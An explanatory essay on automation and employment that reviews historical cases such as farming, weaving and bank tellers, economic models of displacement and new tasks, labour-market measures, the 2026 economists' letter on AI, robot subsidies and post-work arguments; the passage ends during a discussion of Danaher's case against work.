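# Automation and job loss: the historical record and the case for pursuing automation, resisting it or leaving it alone

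## What automation does to jobs, and three ways to respond

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people used to do. It began on a large scale with the spinning machines and steam engines of eighteenth-century Britain, and it has continued through tractors, cash machines and industrial robots to artificial intelligence (AI). For most of that time, economists, governments and workers have argued about how much harm it does, to whom and for how long, and whether to speed it up, slow it down or leave it alone.

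A task is a unit of work within a job, such as counting out cash or answering a customer's question. Most jobs consist of several tasks, and a machine usually takes over some of them and leaves the rest. Schneider and Vipond recount in *The Past and Future of Work* (2023) that economists used to study which skills a new technology rewarded, and began to look at the separate tasks within occupations only in the early 2000s. Later researchers also studied the new tasks that appear as old ones disappear.

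Displacement is the loss of tasks or jobs to machines, whether or not the worker finds other work. An occupation can lose many of its tasks but few of its jobs, and bank tellers are the usual example. According to Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026), a bank branch in the average urban market in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004, because cash machines had taken over part of the work. Branches had also become cheaper to run, and banks opened 43 per cent more of them in urban areas. The extra branches nearly offset the fall in tellers per branch, so few teller jobs were lost overall.

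Farming in the United States shows how large displacement can become. According to the official figures that Dimitri, Effland and Conklin (2005) compiled for the Department of Agriculture in *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*, farms employed 41 per cent of the workforce in 1900, 21.5 per cent in 1930, 16 per cent in 1945, 4 per cent in 1970 and 1.9 per cent in 2000. The amount of land in farming hardly changed over the century, but the equipment did. Farms relied on nearly 22 million work animals in 1900, and tractors had essentially replaced them by 1970.

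The tractor explains only part of the decline. Half of it came before 1930, when farms still had about twenty horses and mules for every tractor. Farming's share of the workforce also shrinks when jobs elsewhere multiply, and the number of people living on farms fell mainly after 1940. Between 1950 and 2000, according to Quartz, the number of self-employed and family farmworkers fell from 7.6 million to about 2.1 million. Farm families also took other work while keeping the farm. About 30 per cent of farmers did some work off the farm in 1930; by 2002, on a somewhat different measure, 93 per cent of farm households had income from outside it. Economists often cite this case because the United States did not end the century with two-fifths of its workers idle, but the employment shares alone do not show how individual farmhands fared after leaving.

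People worried about machines replacing workers long before the tractor. Aristotle imagined a shuttle that wove by itself, and said that master craftsmen would then need no servants and masters no slaves. In 1772 the English writer Thomas Mortimer wished never to see machines such as sawmills, because they would "exclude the labour of thousands of the human race", a passage that Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth quote in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015). The influential economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819, a few years after the Luddites had smashed textile machinery, that machines did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he changed his mind, reasoning that money spent on building machines came out of the fund that paid wages, so machinery could leave part of the population "redundant", at least for a time. He still opposed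 discouraging machines, because capital would go abroad. In 1930, with unemployment very high, John Maynard Keynes wrote that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they were finding new uses for it. He called the result technological unemployment, thought it "a temporary phase of maladjustment", and looked forward to a working week of perhaps 15 hours within a century. Küsters and Schneider found in *What is Technological Unemployment* (2025) that the American economist Sumner Slichter had used the same term in 1928. Slichter expected the problem to be permanent.

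### What "technological unemployment" means

Technological unemployment, in its plainest sense, is lack of work caused by new technology. This definition leaves a lot open. The two economists who popularized the term disagreed about how long such unemployment lasts, and economists have done little since to make the definition more precise.

Küsters and Schneider searched twelve leading economics journals from their first issues onwards and found 133 relevant articles that used the term "technological unemployment". Of these, 85 did not define it. 97 articles stated or implied that technological unemployment is possible in theory and only four denied it, which suggests wide agreement. But 95 gave no indication of how long it might last, and 67 did not indicate whether it affects single workers, an occupation or the whole economy. Only eight discussed permanent technological unemployment, although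 the public argument is largely about permanence. Küsters and Schneider suspect that the apparent consensus may rest on "a mutual misunderstanding", and the counts support their suspicion, since economists who agree that technological unemployment is possible may have quite different events in mind.

Because the term "technological unemployment" is vague, researchers can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it occurred. Suppose that a new loom puts a thousand weavers out of work and that all of them find other jobs within two years. The weavers were technologically unemployed by the definition in the *Oxford Dictionary of Economics*, which covers particular types of worker whose skills become redundant. Other economists use the term for a change in the overall level of unemployment, which a thousand weavers losing their jobs might not affect.

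Küsters and Schneider propose keeping the term "technological unemployment" for displacement without immediate re-employment, and specifying its scale and duration each time. "Impermanent occupational technological unemployment" would then describe what happened to the weavers. "Permanent aggregate technological unemployment" would mean a fall in the total demand for labour that is never offset. These labels are clumsy, but anyone using them has to state how many people are out of work and for how long, and a claim about machines and jobs is hard to test without those two facts.

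They also distinguish unemployment from what they call a post-work world, in which people choose to work less because they have grown richer. By their definition, people are unemployed only while looking for work, so unemployment ends when someone finds a job or chooses to leave the labour force. This distinction is sensible, but it handles some cases awkwardly. A 58-year-old weaver who gives up after searching for a year no longer counts as unemployed, despite having lost the trade for good.

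### Four measures and how they can mislead

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the monthly report on the American labour market, counts people as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for it, and had actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. (Workers who expect an employer to recall them from a layoff need not have looked.) The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people as a percentage of the labour force, which is the employed and the unemployed together. This formula can cause confusion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to U.S. Economy*. A person who gives up looking for work is no longer counted in either the number of unemployed people or the labour force.

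For example, a town of 100 adults might start with 60 who are working, 4 who are looking for work, and 36 who are doing neither.

| | Employed | Unemployed | Outside the labour force | Unemployment rate | Employment-to-population ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 4 | 36 | 6.3% | 60% |
| One jobseeker gives up | 60 | 3 | 37 | 4.8% | 60% |
| One jobseeker finds work instead | 61 | 3 | 36 | 4.7% | 61% |

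The unemployment rate falls by almost the same amount when a jobseeker gives up looking as when one finds work. For example, the American rate slipped to 4.0 per cent in November 2026 because people left the labour force, as Rainey reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). In October 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.1 million unemployed Americans. Another 6.0 million wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed because they had not looked recently or could not start. About 448,000 of them had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them. Adding all 6.0 million to the unemployed would have raised the October rate from 4.1 to about 7.4 per cent.

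The employment-to-population ratio, the share of the adult population that has a job, avoids this problem. In the table it stays at 60 per cent when the jobseeker gives up and rises only when somebody starts work. But it also falls for reasons other than a shortage of jobs. The American version covers everyone aged 16 and over outside the armed forces and institutions such as prisons, so it drops when more people retire or stay in education. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 59.7 per cent in December 2025 and 59.3 per cent in October 2026. In a population of 276 million, the difference is roughly a million people. Discouraged workers and new pensioners could each account for some of it, and part may reflect only the bureau's January update of its population estimates. Researchers therefore often look only at people aged 25 to 54, most of whom have finished their education and not yet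 retired.

The unemployment rate and the employment ratio both count anyone who did any paid work during the survey week as employed, so neither changes when a machine cuts a clerk's week from 40 hours to 10. Data on hours worked can show such cuts. In October 2026, 4.8 million Americans were working part time because an employer had cut their hours or because they could not find a full-time job. But another 22.7 million worked part time for other reasons, and a shorter average week may reflect either scarce work or the leisure that Keynes hoped for. The average American week of 34.4 hours also comes from company payrolls, which count jobs rather than people, so someone with two 20-hour jobs is counted as two 20-hour weeks instead of one 40-hour week.

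The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and land. Automation can change how income is divided between them even if everyone stays in work. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have warned, in Quartz's summary, that automation makes the pie bigger while labour gets a smaller slice. Workers' total pay can still rise when their share falls. If national income rises from 100 to 150 and total pay from 60 to 75, the labour share drops from 60 to 50 per cent, but workers together earn a quarter more. A steady labour share can also hide a large shift in pay from many ordinary employees to a few very well-paid ones.

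A recession, a change in immigration or a wave of retirements can move any of the four measures, so a researcher who attributes a change to a machine has to show what would have happened without the machine.

### Three responses

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what to do. Some would leave automation alone, letting firms and their customers decide which machines are worth having, with government neither promoting nor obstructing the replacement of workers. Others would use public policy and investment to speed automation up, because they regard freeing people from labour as a goal in itself or as the way to a much richer society. A third group would resist automation, slow it down or steer it. Its members range from those who would keep certain machines out altogether to those who welcome new technology but want policy to favour the kinds that raise demand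 for workers.

All three responses concern the speed and direction of technical change, and each can be combined with support for people who lose their jobs. Jean-Baptiste Say, a French economist who knew the cotton industry at first hand, argued in the early nineteenth century against banning machines because he thought a ban would only send the trade to places that allowed them. He also wanted governments to act while machines were still spreading, by employing displaced workers on canals, roads and churches. In the 1930s Slichter proposed a "dismissal wage", a charge on firms for each worker they let go because of new technology. A government could adopt either idea whether it subsidises robots, taxes them or does neither.

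## The case for letting automation take its course

People who would leave automation alone mostly accept that machines destroy jobs. They argue that the same machines also create work, without anyone planning it, by lowering prices, raising incomes and making new products possible. On this view, a government doesn't need to decide which machines are good for workers, and it can offer the same help to people who lose their jobs to a machine, a recession or a change in fashion. The strength of this argument depends on how large each of these effects is, and economists have described several of them precisely enough to estimate their size.

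### The lump-of-labour fallacy

Economists call the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to be done the lump-of-labour fallacy. By this reasoning, if a country needed 100 million hours of work a week and machines took over 20 million of them, a fifth of the workers would be idle unless everyone worked less. David Schloss, a British economist, used the phrase in 1891 to describe the thinking of workers who held back their output so that there would be enough work to go round. Others later used it against campaigners who hoped to cure unemployment by shortening the working day, and against people who feared that immigrants would take jobs from the native-born.

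The reasoning leaves out the money the machines save. If a product becomes cheaper to make, customers pay less, the firm's owners earn more, or the remaining workers get a rise. Whoever receives the saving can spend it, and what they buy takes work to produce. ITIF (2013), an American technology policy think tank, called these "critical second order effects".

The number of jobs in a country also follows the number of people who want them. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, pointed out on a Cato Institute podcast in 2026 that India has far more jobs than the United States because it has far more people. Women's entry into paid work didn't cause the mass unemployment that some American men feared in the 1960s, in part because the women spent what they earned. Cochrane concludes that anyone looking for a long-run worry should worry about wages instead of jobs. This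 concedes a good deal, since everyone can have work while some people earn much less than before.

Pointing out the fallacy refutes the claim that machines must cause lasting unemployment, but it does not prove that they never will. New work may take years to appear, or it may appear in another town and require different skills. Only the historical record can show how quickly it came in the past. The argument also assumes that people can still do something useful that machines cannot do more cheaply.

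### When cheaper goods create more jobs

Automation can even increase employment in the industry that automates. James Bessen worked out when this happens in *AI and Jobs* (2018). The number of workers an industry needs is the amount it sells divided by the amount each worker makes. Suppose automation multiplies output per worker by A. If wages stay the same and the price falls in line with the labour needed per unit, the price drops to 1/A of what it was.

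How much more people then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. For a large price cut these percentages compound, and purchases grow by a factor of A^e. Each worker makes A times as much, so employment changes by a factor of A^e divided by A, or A^(e−1). If e is above 1, the industry hires. If e is below 1, it sheds workers. For an industry that starts with 100 workers and sells 100 units, a doubling of output per worker has these effects:

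| Price elasticity (e) | New price | Units sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | half | 283 | 141 |
| 1 | half | 200 | 100 |
| 0.5 | half | 141 | 71 |

The bottom row shows job losses but leaves out the rest of the economy. Customers there buy 141 units at half the old price, so they spend 71 per cent of what they used to. The other 29 per cent equals the wages of the 29 workers who lost their jobs. If customers spend it on things that other people make at the same wage, it pays for 29 jobs elsewhere. In the top row, customers spend 41 per cent more on the product, and other industries lose enough sales to employ 41 workers. In this very simple economy, the total number of jobs stays the same either way, and everyone can afford more.

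The formula simplifies real economies. It assumes that competition forces firms to pass their savings on to customers, that the elasticity stays constant as the price falls, and that customers' incomes do not change. It leaves out imports and close substitutes. It also covers only machines that help workers produce more, not those that replace them entirely, which Bessen says is rare.

It also treats labour as the only cost. Suppose wages make up 30 per cent of the price, and materials, rent and equipment cost the same as before. Halving the labour per unit then lowers the price by only 15 per cent. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, purchases rise by about 28 per cent, and the industry needs 64 workers instead of 141. Its suppliers would gain some work from the extra sales, but the industry itself would employ fewer people.

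Weaving is the best-known case in which demand grew fast enough. Power looms removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs rose, as Bessen showed in *Toil and Technology* (2015). Cloth became so cheap that people bought much more of it. In American cotton textiles as a whole, output per worker rose nearly 30-fold over the century and consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. Late in the century, factory weavers' pay also rose sharply compared with other workers', because running several looms at once had become a valuable skill. But a count of factory jobs omits the people who had woven by hand. Acemoglu and Johnson, in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), note that the real wages of British cotton weavers did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of the country's largest industries.

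The growth in textile jobs did not last. American makers of woven cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for some of the loss, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. He argues that demand for any product has a natural life cycle. While cloth is expensive, many people own a single set of clothes, and a lower price brings in buyers who want a second shirt or a pair of curtains. Once most households have all the cloth they want, a further price cut sells little more. Bessen's estimates for three American industries follow this pattern:

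| Product | Early price elasticity | Late price elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Doubling output per worker would more than double employment in cotton cloth at the 1810 elasticity but cut it almost in half at the 1995 elasticity. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because Bessen obtained them by fitting one type of curve to each industry's whole history. The fit is very close, but prices and incomes changed together over that time, and the model assumes a link between their effects. The general pattern is more certain, since all three industries gained jobs for decades and then lost them while productivity kept rising.

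The effect of a new machine on jobs depends partly on how much more of the product people want. Bessen argued on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, that industries with a lot of unmet demand today are likely to gain jobs when they automate. In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), he later added that workers in other industries may face disruptive moves into new industries and occupations, even if there is no mass unemployment.

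Bank tellers went through both phases within about forty years. Their jobs at first survived the cash machine because banks opened more branches. Bessen adds that the tellers' remaining work became more valuable, as they handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, particularly small businesses, to whom they could sell profitable services. But economists who still cite this case should also mention the later decline. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Tellers*, counted 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and expects the number to fall another 13 per cent by 2035.

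Banking by phone, unlike the cash machine, gave customers a reason not to visit branches at all. The number of commercial bank branches per head in the United States peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 per cent, according to an essay by David Oks that the investment firm Marcellus reposted. Bessen's formula could not have predicted this, because it assumes that no close substitute for the product appears. A defender of leaving automation alone would say that bank customers now have better banking and money to spend on other things. That may well be true, but it is different from claiming that automation saved the tellers' jobs.

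### Displacement, the productivity effect and new work

Bessen's formula describes one industry at a time. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, describes the whole economy as a list of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, and this displacement reduces the demand for labour. Automation also lowers costs, which raises output and incomes, so firms want more labour for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). Finally, inventors and firms create new tasks that people do better than machines, such as maintaining wind turbines.

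The wage bill, the total that employers pay in wages, equals output multiplied by the labour share. Automation raises output but lowers the labour share. Suppose that national output is 100 and the labour share is 60 per cent, so the wage bill is 60. Automation then raises output by 3 per cent, to 103, but lowers the labour share to 57 per cent. The wage bill is now 58.7, about 2 per cent lower, although the country is richer. Output would have had to rise by more than 5 per cent for workers as a group to break even. If new work then brought the labour share back up to 59 per cent, the wage bill would be 60.8, slightly higher than before automation.

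In the same model, automation that saves little money is worse for workers in general than automation that saves a lot, provided both take over the same number of tasks. Suppose a supermarket pays its cashiers $100,000 a year to scan goods. One machine could do the scanning for $98,000 a year and another for $20,000. The cashiers lose $100,000 in wages in either case. The cheaper machine frees $80,000 for customers or owners to spend, and their spending creates work for others. The more expensive one frees only $2,000, so hardly anyone gains work apart from the people who build and maintain it. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies and give self-checkout tills and automated telephone service as examples.

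The supermarket will install either machine, because it compares its own costs and has no reason to count what the cashiers lose. This is a weakness in the case for leaving automation alone. A defender can answer that nobody outside the firm knows how much a machine will save, and that one that saves $2,000 in its first version may save much more in its fifth.

One of the best theoretical arguments for leaving automation alone comes from *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), in which Acemoglu and Restrepo show that an economy can correct excess automation under certain conditions. When automation makes labour cheaper relative to machines, firms gain less from automating the next task, and inventors gain more from finding new tasks for people. But these conditions may not hold, and even when they do, the correction works through lower relative wages, which hurt workers while it lasts.

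Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for the United States suggest that new tasks roughly offset displacement during the four decades after the Second World War, but that since the late 1980s displacement has been faster and new work slower to appear. They inferred this from changes in the labour share within industries and did not observe the tasks themselves, so other causes of a falling labour share could have affected the result.

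### Measuring new work and lost work

People can list the jobs a machine will remove more easily than the jobs that do not exist yet, which biases them towards pessimism. Economists can count the new jobs afterwards. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles for classifying people's answers and revises it every decade. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared successive editions to find out when each title first appeared. About six in ten American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940.

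This is strong evidence against the idea of a fixed list of jobs, but weaker evidence that automation itself creates jobs to replace the ones it removes. Some new job titles are specialities within old professions, and many exist because of higher incomes or inventions that replaced nobody. Autor and his colleagues used patents to separate inventions that automate an occupation's tasks from inventions that make what its workers produce more useful or valuable. New titles appeared faster after the second kind of invention and more slowly after the first. Between 1940 and 1980, new titles were mostly in middle-paid factory and office work. Since then they have been mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services, so a country can have plenty of new work but little for a redundant machine operator.

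Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, extended the comparison of patents and occupations back to 1850. They used a language model to summarise each patent. Official descriptions of American workers' tasks begin only in 1939, so they had another model search the web and list the tasks of every census occupation in each decade, an average of about fourteen per occupation. They converted all the texts into lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. A task counted as exposed to a patent if their match was among the closest 5 per cent.

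They calculated each occupation's average exposure across its tasks and how concentrated that exposure was in a few of them. Concentration matters because a worker who no longer has to do one task can spend the time on another. The automatic telephone exchange took over nearly everything an operator did. A program that fills in expense claims saves an academic economist some time but doesn't change the rest of the job.

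Employment grew by 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade in occupations whose average exposure was one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) higher. Among occupations with the same average exposure, one standard deviation more concentration added 6 to 7 points to employment growth. An occupation one standard deviation higher on both measures would therefore have recovered about half of the loss. Inventors might have targeted occupations that were already short of workers, which would confuse cause and effect. To check, Liu and colleagues predicted patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields, such as advances in information storage that later led to better computers, and got nearly the same results.

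The benefits of invention also spread within industries. NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that where the number of relevant patents grew faster, employment across the industry's occupations grew by about 8 to 11 percentage points more over ten years. These findings fit the hands-off case quite well. Machines reduce employment in the occupations they affect most directly, but there are measurable gains elsewhere in the same industry that a list of automated tasks would not show.

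Liu and colleagues use patents to compare occupations and industries with one another, so their estimates cannot show whether technology raised or lowered the total number of jobs. If new machines had reduced every occupation's growth by 5 percentage points, the comparisons would look the same. The effects are also modest compared with the usual variation in occupations' growth. Growth over a decade had a standard deviation of about 75 percentage points, and the two exposure measures alone account for only about 2 per cent of the variation. For 1880 to 1920, when American industry was changing very quickly, the estimates are close to zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that immigration, cheaper transport and changes in how the census defined occupations may have hidden the effects, or that the machines of that period helped workers more than later ones did.

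The kind of work at risk has changed as well. The exposure of manual tasks to new technology was associated with falling employment throughout. For cognitive tasks, such as calculating and writing, exposure was associated with rising employment until about 1960 and falling employment afterwards, as computers began to do the work instead of assisting with it. For tasks that involve dealing with people, exposure had no consistent effect. Liu and colleagues used these results to simulate the effects of AI, which they assume will take over cognitive tasks that need less than five years of training. In the simulation, demand shifts towards occupations whose workers are lower paid, less educated and more often male, the reverse of the twentieth-century pattern. The forecast depends on their assumption about which tasks AI can do, which may already be too narrow.

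### The "We Must Act Now" letter

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a short letter calling for action on AI and the economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), names the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the letter's organisers. Nearly 2,000 people had signed within two days, according to Axios's *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen and the historian Niall Ferguson on the right. Senior figures at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, according to Human Resources Director's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (2026).

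The signatories wrote that AI may become far more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more, and much faster, than the Industrial Revolution did. They said both "large-scale job displacement" and large gains in living standards were possible. They asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study what is coming and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" towards complementing people. They proposed no particular law, tax or programme.

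Korinek sees the matter as urgent because societies had decades to adapt to steam, to electricity and to computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, called for democratic choices instead of "letting market forces play out", as ABC News reported in *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Acemoglu, who also signed, told Guggenheim, in *AI & Tech Brief* (2026), that 10 per cent job displacement within a decade was likely.

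Economists disagree about what will happen to jobs, despite the long list of names. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, eight expected AI to make no net difference to the number of jobs, five expected a net loss and three a net gain, according to an article excerpted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). A prediction of large-scale displacement is also consistent with the case for leaving automation alone, because the mechanisms described above start with displacement.

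Defenders of a hands-off policy have criticized the call for steering more than the forecast. Cochrane hopes that AI will be as important as the steam engine, and is glad that no policymaker steered the steam engine. He wants anyone who proposes regulation to identify a market failure and show that the regulation would fix it. The cashiers' lost wages would not be a market failure by themselves, because in standard theory, when someone's labour loses value, others gain from the lower cost. Long unemployment is a better candidate, since nobody benefits from the hours of a person who wants to work and cannot. Cochrane would answer that such unemployment has not appeared, and that governments can react if it does.

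Noah Smith, an economics writer, raised a more practical problem when he explained why he had not signed. His Noahpinion post *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* argues that inventors cannot know whether a tool will replace workers or help them. James Watt could not have listed the uses of steam power in 1765. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but hospitals went on to hire more of them at higher pay. Smith thinks a committee that tried to favour inventions that help workers would hand out rewards and punishments almost at random. This is a strong objection to choosing between lines of research, but a weaker one to policies that need no such forecast, such as taxing labour and machines at the same rate.

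Others think the evidence does not yet justify action. In FEE's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), Mani Basharzad argues for waiting until there are clear signs of widespread economic harm, because early rules could protect established firms and keep new ones out. Waiting has advantages when nobody knows which workers will need help, but it works only if the harm becomes visible while there is still time to respond. If Acemoglu's 10 per cent were spread evenly over ten years and many occupations, 1 per cent of jobs would be lost each year, which a healthy labour market could probably absorb. The same loss within two years, or mostly among office workers in a few cities, would be far harder to handle if the legislature had not yet designed programmes to respond.

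*Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, by geekway, offers an alternative version of the letter that could serve as a compromise. It keeps the warning that AI's shocks might come quickly, but replaces the aim of steering the technology with a call for governments and companies to build the ability "to respond quickly and effectively" to problems as they arise. People who want to leave automation alone could sign this version without giving up their main argument, because faster unemployment payments or better data on layoffs would not require anyone to decide which machines to build.

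## The case for pursuing automation deliberately

People who want to speed up automation believe that markets left alone will bring too little of it or bring it too late, but they want it for different reasons. Some hope for higher productivity and better pay in an economy where most people still have jobs. Others hope machines will take over paid work so that people can stop doing it. The founders of Mechanize, an American AI company, expect machines to take over nearly every job whatever anyone decides, and would like that to happen soon.

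### Faster automation for growth

*Managing automation* (2017), a paper by Carys Roberts, Mathew Lawrence and Loren King for the British think tank IPPR, argued that Britain had too few robots. Britain had 33 for every 10,000 employees, against 93 in the United States and 213 in Japan, although its smaller manufacturing sector explained part of the gap. The top 1 per cent of British firms had raised their productivity by about 6 per cent a year since 2000, while about a third of firms had not raised theirs at all. IPPR therefore cared more about spreading existing machines than about inventing new ones. It cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that three-quarters of the possible productivity gains would come from ordinary firms copying what the best firms already do.

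A defender of leaving automation alone would ask why firms don't buy these machines if they are profitable. IPPR blames weak managers in many British firms, patents that slow the spread of new methods, and employees having too little say in how their firms use technology. Spencer (2018), in *Fear and hope in an age of mass automation*, argues more simply that labour is cheap. Hand car washes survive in Britain because people will do the work for low pay. Where Spencer is right, a firm that doesn't automate isn't making a mistake, and higher wages would probably do more than advice and grants to lead it to automate.

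The growth argument is more urgent because rich countries are ageing. A country's output is the number of its workers multiplied by what each of them produces. Growth in employment supplied almost half of the growth in output in the major economies between 1964 and 2014, according to IPPR, but it cannot continue to do so as more people retire. If 60 of every 100 people work and each produces £50,000 a year, output per head is £30,000. If only 50 of them work 20 years later, each has to produce £60,000 just to keep output per head the same, which requires productivity growth of about 0.9 per cent a year.

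An ageing workforce is a good reason to want automation, and it partly answers the fear of job losses, because machines could fill the places of people who retire. It is a weaker reason for subsidies, because a shortage of workers pushes up wages, which already encourages firms to automate.

IPPR's figures for the benefits are less convincing than its reasoning. It says in its summary that faster automation could add 0.8 to 1.4 per cent a year to British productivity growth and raise GDP by 10 per cent by 2030. The growth figure is McKinsey's estimate for the whole world, and the GDP figure is PwC's estimate of the total effect of AI. Neither shows how much a government would gain by speeding up adoption.

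IPPR calls its policy "managed acceleration" because it expects automation to widen inequality if governments do nothing more than speed it up. British jobs that machines could technically do paid £290 billion a year in wages, and low-paid jobs were far more exposed than well-paid ones. IPPR would therefore give smaller firms grants, loans and advice, and give less qualified workers who lose their jobs a £2,000 retraining allowance. It also proposes a Citizens' Wealth Fund, which would own shares and other assets on the public's behalf and pay everyone a dividend. The plan depends on a forecast that automation will move people between jobs over several decades rather than eliminate work.

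### What subsidies for machines have done

A government that wants more automation can pay for research, let firms deduct the cost of equipment from their taxes more quickly, or pay part of the price of a robot. The tax break and the subsidy can lead firms to install machines that cost more than they save. A supermarket that spends $100,000 a year on cashiers would refuse a scanning machine that cost $105,000 a year. With a 10 per cent subsidy, the machine costs the supermarket only $94,500, so it replaces the cashiers. The supermarket and the taxpayer together then spend $105,000 on work that used to cost $100,000. Such a subsidy makes sense only if it brings some further benefit, such as helping other firms learn from the machine or freeing the cashiers for work where they are badly needed.

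China has tried such subsidies on a large scale. Its cities introduced robot subsidies at different times, and *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?* (Ma, 2024) uses the differences in timing to estimate their effects. Applications for robot patents rose by 13 per cent. The turnover of larger industrial firms also rose, but the number of new firms entering manufacturing fell by 14 per cent. These results are discouraging for IPPR's hope that public money will help weaker firms to catch up. Yuxiao Hu and Ma later extended the research. *Discussion of “How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?”* (Su, 2025) reports their conclusion that the subsidies increase total output but reduce total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined), because they widen the differences in automation between firms.

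Cheaper equipment seems to help firms most when they have trouble borrowing. Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Gains from Targeting?*, studied China's subsidy for imported machinery and other capital goods, the largest programme of its kind in the world. The subsidy raised investment and improved several measures of firms' performance, especially at firms that were short of credit.

China's broader industrial subsidies have a worse record. The economist Lee Branstetter found that between 2007 and 2018 less productive firms tended to receive more subsidies, and that their productivity then grew more slowly. Even money meant for upgrading equipment did not raise productivity growth, although subsidies did increase employment in the year firms received them. *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China’s Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a study by Stanford's centre for research on the Chinese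 economy (SCCEI), examined about 1,700 listed manufacturers. It found that this national plan for strategic industries had little effect on productivity or innovation. Firms in the plan were more productive before it began, so simply comparing them with other firms would have made the plan look successful.

The effect of any one policy is also hard to isolate. A humanoid robot maker in Beijing that has the right official status can use more than a dozen support schemes run by a single city bureau, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Policy Support for Robotics Firms Shows Defense Integration*.

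Higher output would not necessarily benefit the workers concerned. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, followed Chinese households over time and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to industrial robots lowered employment by 7 per cent and hourly earnings by 8 per cent. Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, found that robots offset some of the job losses in places where exports had slowed. Both findings could be correct, since a town might keep a factory open by automating it while the people whose tasks the robots took over earn less. Both studies cover robots in general, whether or not a government helped to pay for them.

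### Automation as freedom from work

Some of IPPR's readers wanted much more than growth. In *Towards a Post-Work Economy*, Lewis praised its paper on behalf of Autonomy, a think tank interested in a future with far less paid work. In *Inventing the Future*, the best-known manifesto for such a future, Srnicek and Williams (2015) urge the political left to stop defending jobs and to use machines to get rid of "boring and demeaning work". A review in The Pensive Quill (2016) lists their four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income (a regular payment to everybody, working or not) and a weaker work ethic.

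In *Demanding a Post-Work World* (2015), the philosopher John Danaher explains how Srnicek and Williams's demands fit together. On his account, they believe that capitalism already needs a shrinking share of the population and treats the rest badly. They cite a Gallup poll in which only 13 per cent of people worldwide felt engaged in their jobs. They want a three-day weekend, partly because employers have to offer better terms when labour is scarce. They also want a basic income that people can live on, paid on top of other welfare payments. A basic income could itself encourage automation. If people could afford to turn down jobs at a hand car wash, the owner would have to pay more, and a machine would start to look cheaper than workers.

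Danaher objects that full automation would destroy the bargaining power that the other demands are supposed to build. London's train drivers can cause disruption by striking because the trains don't run without them, but they couldn't if machines already did their work. Srnicek and Williams could answer that workers should win a basic income first, while employers still need them. But then Srnicek and Williams should not want automation as fast as possible, since it might arrive before workers have won anything in return.

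Danaher nevertheless defends technological unemployment, by which he means a world where people no longer need jobs. He defines work as any activity that people do for economic reward or in the hope of one, which leaves out housework and subsistence farming. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Case Against Work*, he argues that labour markets in most rich countries have settled into a pattern that is very bad for many workers and is getting worse. He gives three reasons:

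- Employers have great power over people's lives. Some search workers' bags or change their shifts at short notice, and the insurer Aetna paid staff a bonus for proving that they slept enough.
- Companies increasingly outsource work to people on short contracts, who bear more of the costs and risks themselves.
- Work takes over people's minds outside working hours. Students, for example, choose hobbies that will look good to employers.

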